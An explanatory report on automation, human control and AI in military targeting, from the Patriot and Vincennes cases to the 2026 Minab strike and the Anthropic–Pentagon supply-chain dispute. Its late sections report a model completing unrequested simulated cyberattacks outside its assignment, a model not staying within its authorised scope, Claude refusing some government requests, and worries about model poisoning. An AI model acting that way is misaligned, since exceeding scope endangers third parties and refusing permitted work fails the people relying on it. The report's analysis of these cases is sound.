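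The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its computers classify each object the radar tracks and, as MIT Technology Review explains, show the results to the crew as icons. For the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

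One serious weakness, in identification friend or foe (IFF), was well known before the war. Armed forces rely on this system, in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted version, Mode 4, had already performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it.

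Training was a second weakness, though the Army may have recognised it only afterwards. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track for an IFF code, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. FlightGlobal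 adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that the safeguards around them had failed one after another.

| Safeguard | Why it did not protect the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria in the software | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and were so broad that a descending aircraft met them |
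| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with other units | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbour |
| Procedure for aircraft whose IFF has failed | The Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed |
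| Return routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions and reach of the Patriot batteries |
| The Patriot crew's judgment | Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms |

Aviation Week reported at the time that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But transponders sometimes fail, so a weapon that uses a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile needs another way to identify friendly aircraft.

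The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had no way of knowing this, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right. They could have stopped the engagement, but the symbol showed them the computer's conclusion without the evidence for it, and they couldn't understand the situation in time.

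On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Public accounts differ on how large a part a person played in the decision to fire. A database of AI incidents, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. In his account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready when a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, and the battery fired because it was still in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the order was meant only to prepare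 the launchers but in effect allowed the system to fire, and the people giving and receiving it didn't realise this in time.

In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, thinking it was an enemy one. According to Fox News, the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though these figures work out to about 4,600 to 1. As in the false-alarm calculation for the imaginary base, friendly traffic was so heavy that even rare errors mattered. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. If each of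 the 60 units had seen every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to make that mistake.

The board nevertheless called the missile defence a substantial success. The Patriots stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and no missile did any damage. Withdrawing the system would have exposed the troops it protected. Instead, the board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of failure. The ministry was carrying out the British recommendations by May 2004.

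These changes are sensible, but a crew that must approve every shot can handle fewer targets at once, as at the imaginary base. The board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which makes it harder to choose one setting for the whole campaign.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake fifteen years earlier. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

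The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could fire automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, authorised this shot. His crew had told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the system's recovered data that Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing, with a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use. They concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

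They attributed the misreading mainly to stress and expectation. The crew were already under attack, and once somebody had suggested an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit. One operator probably picked up a military code from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A sailor checked a timetable of commercial flights but didn't find the matching flight. The crew also knew the danger of hesitating, because in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

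The equipment's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display during the battle. A system can have correct data and still display it in a way that people under pressure will misread. The investigators recommended displaying altitude more clearly, and the Navy later paid for research into how crews make decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

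Rogers could have stopped the attack at any moment before launch, and the information that should have led him to do so was already aboard his ship. Telling crews to trust their systems less would not have helped him, though it might have helped the Patriot crew.

### Why people accept automated advice

The Patriot crew's error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and stop looking for evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish acting on wrong advice from overlooking a problem because no alarm sounded. Both habits are partly reasonable, because checking software that is right 99 times in 100 is usually a waste of effort, and an operator with 50 tracks can't check them all.

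Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested people's tendency to overtrust AI in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, identified it from memory, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in more than half of cases in one experiment and about two-thirds in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first answers to about 50% on their final ones.

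The result is unusually clear because the advice contained no information, so any deference to it was a mistake. The experimenters had also warned participants that the robot could be wrong. But the participants were volunteers who had seen the images only briefly, and someone who remembers an image poorly has a reason to listen to a second opinion. Trained officers with time to look again might defer less, or they might defer more if their own service had certified the system.

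A larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so it can't show how training would affect their reliance on AI. But it gives commanders reason to worry about crews whose only instruction is a short introduction from the supplier.

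Over-reliance can remove most of the benefit of having a person check. Suppose the software at the imaginary base wrongly marks 100 harmless objects. An operator who looks at each one properly would catch 95 of them, so the gun would fire at five. If the operator accepts the software's label without looking in half the cases, the gun would fire at about 52, even though a person still approves every shot.

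*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) makes the same point about human supervision in general. Whether a person must approve each step ("in the loop") or watches and intervenes if necessary ("on the loop"), they may not understand the system, may be too slow, or may be unable to follow everything it does. Wood and Rebera still think people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about what the system does. In their example, a security guard's software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but the guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. They also treat judgment as a finite resource, which suggests that commanders should save it for the cases that need it most.

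Unlike the Patriot crew, the guard has a picture to look at and time to study it. Good character cannot make up for the lack of either, so a buyer who wants human judgment to act as a safeguard should ask what independent evidence the operator will see and how many seconds they will have to examine it.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the usual demand for human control is too narrow because it assumes that someone will manage each of a machine's actions. They would rather build on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to proceed. This broader view is useful in the Tornado case because, by the time the symbol appeared, people had already decided what the software would count as a missile, where aircraft would fly and whether the battery would operate without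 its radios. They had made those decisions over months, during which someone could have changed them.

But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose well enough to depart from the plan when it no longer serves that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can satisfy several of its principles. A Patriot battery could not infer that its commander would want to spare a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Until a machine can make that kind of inference, its commander has to set limits in advance that are narrow enough to work without supervision.

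### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile entered service in the 1980s. It could fly about 460 kilometres, far past the horizon of the ship that launched it, and then search for a target with its own radar. At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took about half an hour, long enough for a warship travelling at 30 knots to move nearly 30 kilometres in any direction, or for a merchant ship to sail into the area. The radar could find a ship but was much less able to tell whose it was. The crew that fired the missile could not see what it had found or call it back.

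The Navy never used the missile in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. Writers often attribute the withdrawal to the risk of hitting the wrong ship. Scharre supports this explanation by citing a retired naval officer, who recalled doubts about where a target would be when the missile arrived and what else might be nearby. His testimony is good evidence of what officers worried about, but weaker evidence of why the Navy withdrew the missile.

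The timing suggests other motives. The Soviet fleet, the main target, had ceased to be a serious threat, and budgets were shrinking. The 1991 Gulf War had also shown the demand for land-attack Tomahawks, and the Navy converted anti-ship missiles to that role. No official document ranking these motives seems to be public. The risk of misidentification probably made the missile less useful and easier to give up, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the withdrawal was a moral renunciation of autonomous weapons.

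In 2015 a newer Tomahawk hit a moving ship in a test while an aircraft sent it updates on the target's position over a data link. The Navy has since returned to anti-ship Tomahawks, presumably because of China's growing fleet, but the link also addresses the old objection that nobody could correct the missile after launch.

### Brimstone in Afghanistan

Britain kept its autonomous missile, Brimstone, and added another mode. Brimstone entered service with the RAF in 2005 and was designed to destroy columns of tanks. An aircraft's crew could fire several at an area, and each missile would search for armoured vehicles with its radar. The crew could restrict the search to a particular zone, and a missile that found no suitable target there would destroy itself.

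In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to identify each target. In 2008 the Ministry of Defence ordered an urgent modification that added a laser seeker to the missile. In the new mode, an operator keeps a laser spot on the target and the missile flies to it. The operator can understand the attack and can stop it until the last few seconds, for example by moving the spot to open ground if a child runs into the street.

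The ministry and the manufacturer, MBDA, say the change was meant to keep a person in control and reduce harm to civilians. That motive is better documented than the one for withdrawing the Tomahawk, but it was not the only one. The RAF would have needed a different seeker regardless of the risk to civilians, because the Taliban had no tank columns and a radar designed to recognise armour was of little use against a man on a motorcycle.

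The RAF's use of Brimstone in Libya helps to separate the two motives. In September 2011 its Tornados reportedly fired about two dozen of the missiles in their original, autonomous radar mode at a group of government armoured vehicles. Britain would probably not have used this mode three years later if it had rejected it on principle. The RAF seems to have limited the mode by place and type of target, judging it acceptable against armoured vehicles in open country but not in Afghan villages.

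### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has recently considered giving people a smaller role in choosing targets. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, its procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

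The difference between initiating and monitoring an attack matters most when the person is confused, distracted or overloaded. If that person does nothing, a weapon they only monitor will still attack, whereas one that needs them to initiate the attack will not. Hesitation by the Patriot operators would have saved the Tornado's crew in a system that needed their approval to fire, but not in one they only monitored.

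The doctrine also warns the military against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the new material on AI and on reducing civilian harm as the main updates.

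When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The statement also depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. If software ranks 1,000 targets and an officer approves the list, a human is in the loop, but the ranking may already have determined which targets get attention.

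Doctrine does not authorise any particular weapon, and Directive 3000.09 still requires room for human judgment. But doctrine has a gradual influence, because officers train and plan according to it and companies build what they expect the services to want. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders have little chance to question the change before it affects what companies build.

### The strike on a school in Minab

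On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawks hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Most accounts say more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, although The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it during the campaign to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). People approved the school as a target after a process in which Maven had a central place, and the Tomahawks did not select it themselves.

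The fullest account of the Pentagon's own investigation comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, in a report published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of failures:

- The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018.
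- One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.
- Planners had to prepare an attack that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Maven reduced work on target lists that had once taken hours to several minutes.
- Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site.
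- Some personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Nobody has explained why they expected that. If the officials are right, these people took the absence of an alarm as evidence that there was no problem, which is the less obvious kind of automation error. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more.

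Three sources told CNN, however, that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether that platform was Maven, or whether the people who ignored the alerts were those who expected Maven to warn them. The lesson depends on whether the crews received a warning. If no warning appeared, they misunderstood the system. If one did appear and somebody dismissed it, that person had the information and the power to stop but carried on because of schedule pressure.

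Unlike the Patriot crew, the planners did not have a missile coming towards them, and their time pressure was also partly a choice. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with recent satellite images. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. The real process is surely more complicated, but much of this checking could have been done before the war began.

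In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports the mission's conclusion that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, failed to verify it adequately, and acted recklessly. The State Department rejected the findings and said it gave the report no credibility.

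According to press reports, the mission based its legal reasoning on the failure to verify the target. That reasoning would be the same whether the unverified information came from software or a paper file, so it cannot establish what part AI played. The mission also referred to a commander, while Pentagon officials emphasized an outdated site classification, though planners could have relied on both.

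No published inquiry has established that AI caused the strike. Officials have described over-reliance on Maven as one of several contributing factors, but the public can't check the evidence for this or how much it contributed. It remains unknown whether Maven moved the school up the target list or only passed along a target that people had already entered, what the approving officers saw on their screens, and whether anyone opened a recent image. It's also unclear whether the civilian-harm team would have caught the error if asked.

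The Pentagon could answer some of these questions by publishing its report, which officials described as all but complete months ago. It also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the main report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have come out by early December. Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill would force the Pentagon to release it, though the House draft would require release only to the House armed services committee.

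Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new functions have already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest a similar automated check against public sources such as Google Maps. Such software might have saved the school, because it can compare thousands of sites with recent maps without fatigue. But officers who know about the check may look less carefully themselves, so its owners would need to measure how many outdated targets it misses and tell the officers the result.

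## Limits set by the supplier

Palantir changed Maven after the strike on the school in Minab. A supplier can also act before anything goes wrong. If it considers a task too dangerous, it can prohibit that use by contract or withhold the capability.

With a contract, the supplier delivers the complete system and the customer promises not to use it for certain tasks. Suppose the company that makes the gun at the imaginary air base sells it on condition that the crew never turns on automatic mode. The switch still works, so only the promise keeps the commander from using it during a raid. If the company cannot read the gun's records, it will probably never find out that the crew broke the promise.

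The company could withhold the capability by leaving out the software for automatic mode or refusing to sell the gun at all. The commander then could not break the limit, even in an emergency. But the base would have no automatic mode if a dozen drones arrived, and independent testers could not get the software to examine it. The company could also change its mind without asking anyone.

Developers of language models can also train a model to refuse some requests, or add classifiers, which are programs that detect and block such requests. For ordinary users, this has much the same effect as withholding the capability, but anyone who can switch the classifiers off still has access to it.

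### Anthropic's contract and "any lawful use"

The American developer Anthropic relied on a contract to limit what the Pentagon did with its language model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed, in its list of undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

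Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do. The military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

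Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better test results could answer the first objection, and new legislation could answer the second. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and neither tests nor legislation would remove that objection.

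Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

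Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that already relied on it. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's business partners from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

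The air campaign against Iran began a day later, and US forces used Claude in it, mainly through Maven. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped identify and rank targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's two exclusions did not prevent this use, because people approved the targets. Its contract distinguished weapons that act alone from software that advises, but advice can also lead to deaths. It is not known whether Claude played any part in choosing the school.

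### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March, and the results conflict.

| | Designation under section 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
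| Risk the law covers, as the court read it | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | A supplier may deny or limit a function the government needs, with or without malice |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked for the time being | 8 April: left in force for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote in March that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with the government. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, had told her that Anthropic might manipulate its software so that it stopped working as the department expected. The government gave notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

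The judges in Washington were more cautious about interfering and left the second designation in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

By August Lin had the government's evidence and found it thin. The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new model, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it. The government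 then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why testing would miss this.

*Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. If the lawyers are right, the Pentagon has reason to distrust every supplier's model and to keep such models out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted.

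Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a proper hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252, which does not let him bar contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. As evidence of the real motive, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to an agreement. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another company.

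After the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (*Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Washington Examiner). He was right, because Lin had struck down only one of the two designations.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could supply altered versions later. They also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

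The majority also gave weight to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. In Lin's case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The courts drew opposite conclusions from overlapping facts partly because only Lin applied a law that requires an adversary.

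On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

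In the meantime, the second designation binds contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises those on defence programmes to treat it as an active requirement. The article reported in October that there had been no further action in the California case since Lin made her injunction permanent.

### Who should decide what a model is for

Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. A developer has usually tested its model more than any customer, so its warning that the model cannot do a job safely is useful evidence. The warning also went against the company's immediate interests. Anthropic estimated in court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.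 The refusal was not necessarily selfless, since a reputation for caution may attract other customers.

A developer knows less than a commander about the threat, the terrain and the alternatives, and it doesn't answer to voters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on, because commanders then can't be sure of having it.

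The seriousness of that objection depends on when the supplier exercises its control. Michael stated in court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to an excluded use. If so, the Pentagon was right to object, because nobody at the air base could phone the manufacturer in the 50 seconds before a drone reaches the fence. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A buyer can read a fixed exclusion before signing and go to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same exclusion, companies would in effect have decided what the armed forces could do.

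The Pentagon's preferred "any lawful use" clause has a weakness too, because the law forbids very little in this area. Directive 3000.09 bans no type of weapon, and the department can rewrite it. Lawfulness is also not enough to justify fielding a system, since a lawful use can still be reckless. The clause does not oblige the Pentagon to put Claude in a weapon, and the department's own tests and reviews would still apply. Those checks become more important when the supplier's limits are removed.

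A supplier's exclusion is a poor substitute for a law because it applies only to that supplier's product. Anthropic's exclusions stopped applying wherever the Pentagon replaced Claude with a model whose maker had not insisted on them. The people a mistake would harm cannot enforce such a contract, and the supplier and the Pentagon can change it without telling them. A statute would bind every supplier and every secretary of war until Congress changed it, and the Senate committee's proposal to write the 3000.09 review into law would be a step toward one.

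Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, does not fill the gap, because the next president can withdraw it. Officials who follow its instruction to test AI and choose suitable systems also need the company that built a model to tell them about its weaknesses. Penalties like those imposed on Anthropic give other companies a reason to keep quiet. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

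### The terms other developers accepted

The January strategy requires the same clause in every AI contract, so a developer signing a new contract must accept the clause or negotiate an exception. In practice, the two outcomes differ in who decides that a use is off limits.

| Terms | Uses they exclude | Who can stop an excluded use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial policy | Those for which it considers Claude unsuitable or not ready | Anthropic, whose software monitors activity and can sometimes intervene |
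| Anthropic's final offer to the Pentagon | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon, because Anthropic cannot see the use |
| "Any lawful use" | Unlawful ones | The Pentagon's commanders and lawyers |

Huamani reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he is a poor judge of it because his company had just lost the business. His remark still suggests that OpenAI relied at least partly on technical safeguards, which can block requests that a contract can only forbid. How much these safeguards protect anyone depends on what they block and whether the customer can have them removed.

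The Pentagon has also publicly described Anthropic's terms as stricter than they appear in the court record. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a risk because it would not allow its software to be used for managing battles or developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record describes only two remaining exclusions, and neither is that broad. Michael may have meant restrictions that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

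### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has recently restricted access to some capabilities. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

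*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These results show that anyone who receives the unrestricted version needs ways to contain it other than the classifiers. All the attacks were simulated, and the figures do not measure how often the released version would fail, because its classifiers are on.

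Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In a weapon, that fault would undermine limited fielding, because a commander who confines a system to one sector and one kind of target relies on it to stay within those limits.

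OpenAI made both decisions itself. Outsiders could partly check the first because a government institute had tested the model, but its findings appeared more than three weeks after the release began. The second rests on internal tests that nobody else can repeat unless OpenAI gives them the model. Both decisions probably meant giving up sales, which makes the stated reasons more believable. But OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber functions, and it will decide when that is safe.

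### Clauses a buyer can write

A buyer can put its own limits in the contract, which avoids the objection that a company is deciding how the armed forces fight. A Pentagon official who has to accept "any lawful use" could put the list of permitted tasks in the fielding approval instead. For the gun at the air base, the clauses might look like this:

| Clause | Example | What goes wrong without it |
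|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | The gun may fire without approval only over empty ground, at small, slow objects, after a person has declared a raid | Crews drift into uses that nobody has tested |
| Fixed version | The supplier delivers the exact version that passed the trial and cannot alter it remotely | The test results describe a different product |
| Access for testers | Independent testers may try to defeat the system and report what they find | The buyer has to rely on the supplier's demonstration |
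| Records | The system logs every object, label and shot, and the buyer owns the log | Nobody can count errors or reconstruct an accident |
| Notice of changes | The supplier describes each change in advance, and the buyer may refuse it | An update arrives before anyone can test it |
| Right to suspend | The commander may switch off any function at any time without a penalty | Obeying a stop condition becomes expensive |

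The list of permitted tasks should describe actions and places, because people disagree about what "fully autonomous" covers. Such a list also helps the buyer choose the right product. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the general commercial model instead of the one made for government. If the agency and its supplier had agreed on a list of tasks beforehand, they might have noticed the mismatch.

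A fixed version is practical when the model runs on the buyer's systems, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude do. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may be able to replace it without the users noticing. The contract clause fixing the version should also cover compression, which reduced models' compliance with the law in the *WARBENCH* tests. A fixed version keeps its faults, including security holes, so the contract also needs a procedure for urgent repairs.

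Testers need written permission because a licence may forbid trying to break the software or publishing the results. They should also get the supplier's list of known failures, and the buyer should promise in the contract not to punish the supplier for an honest list. Other buyers would do well to copy the Pentagon, which already runs its own evaluations of new Claude models without Anthropic's supervision.

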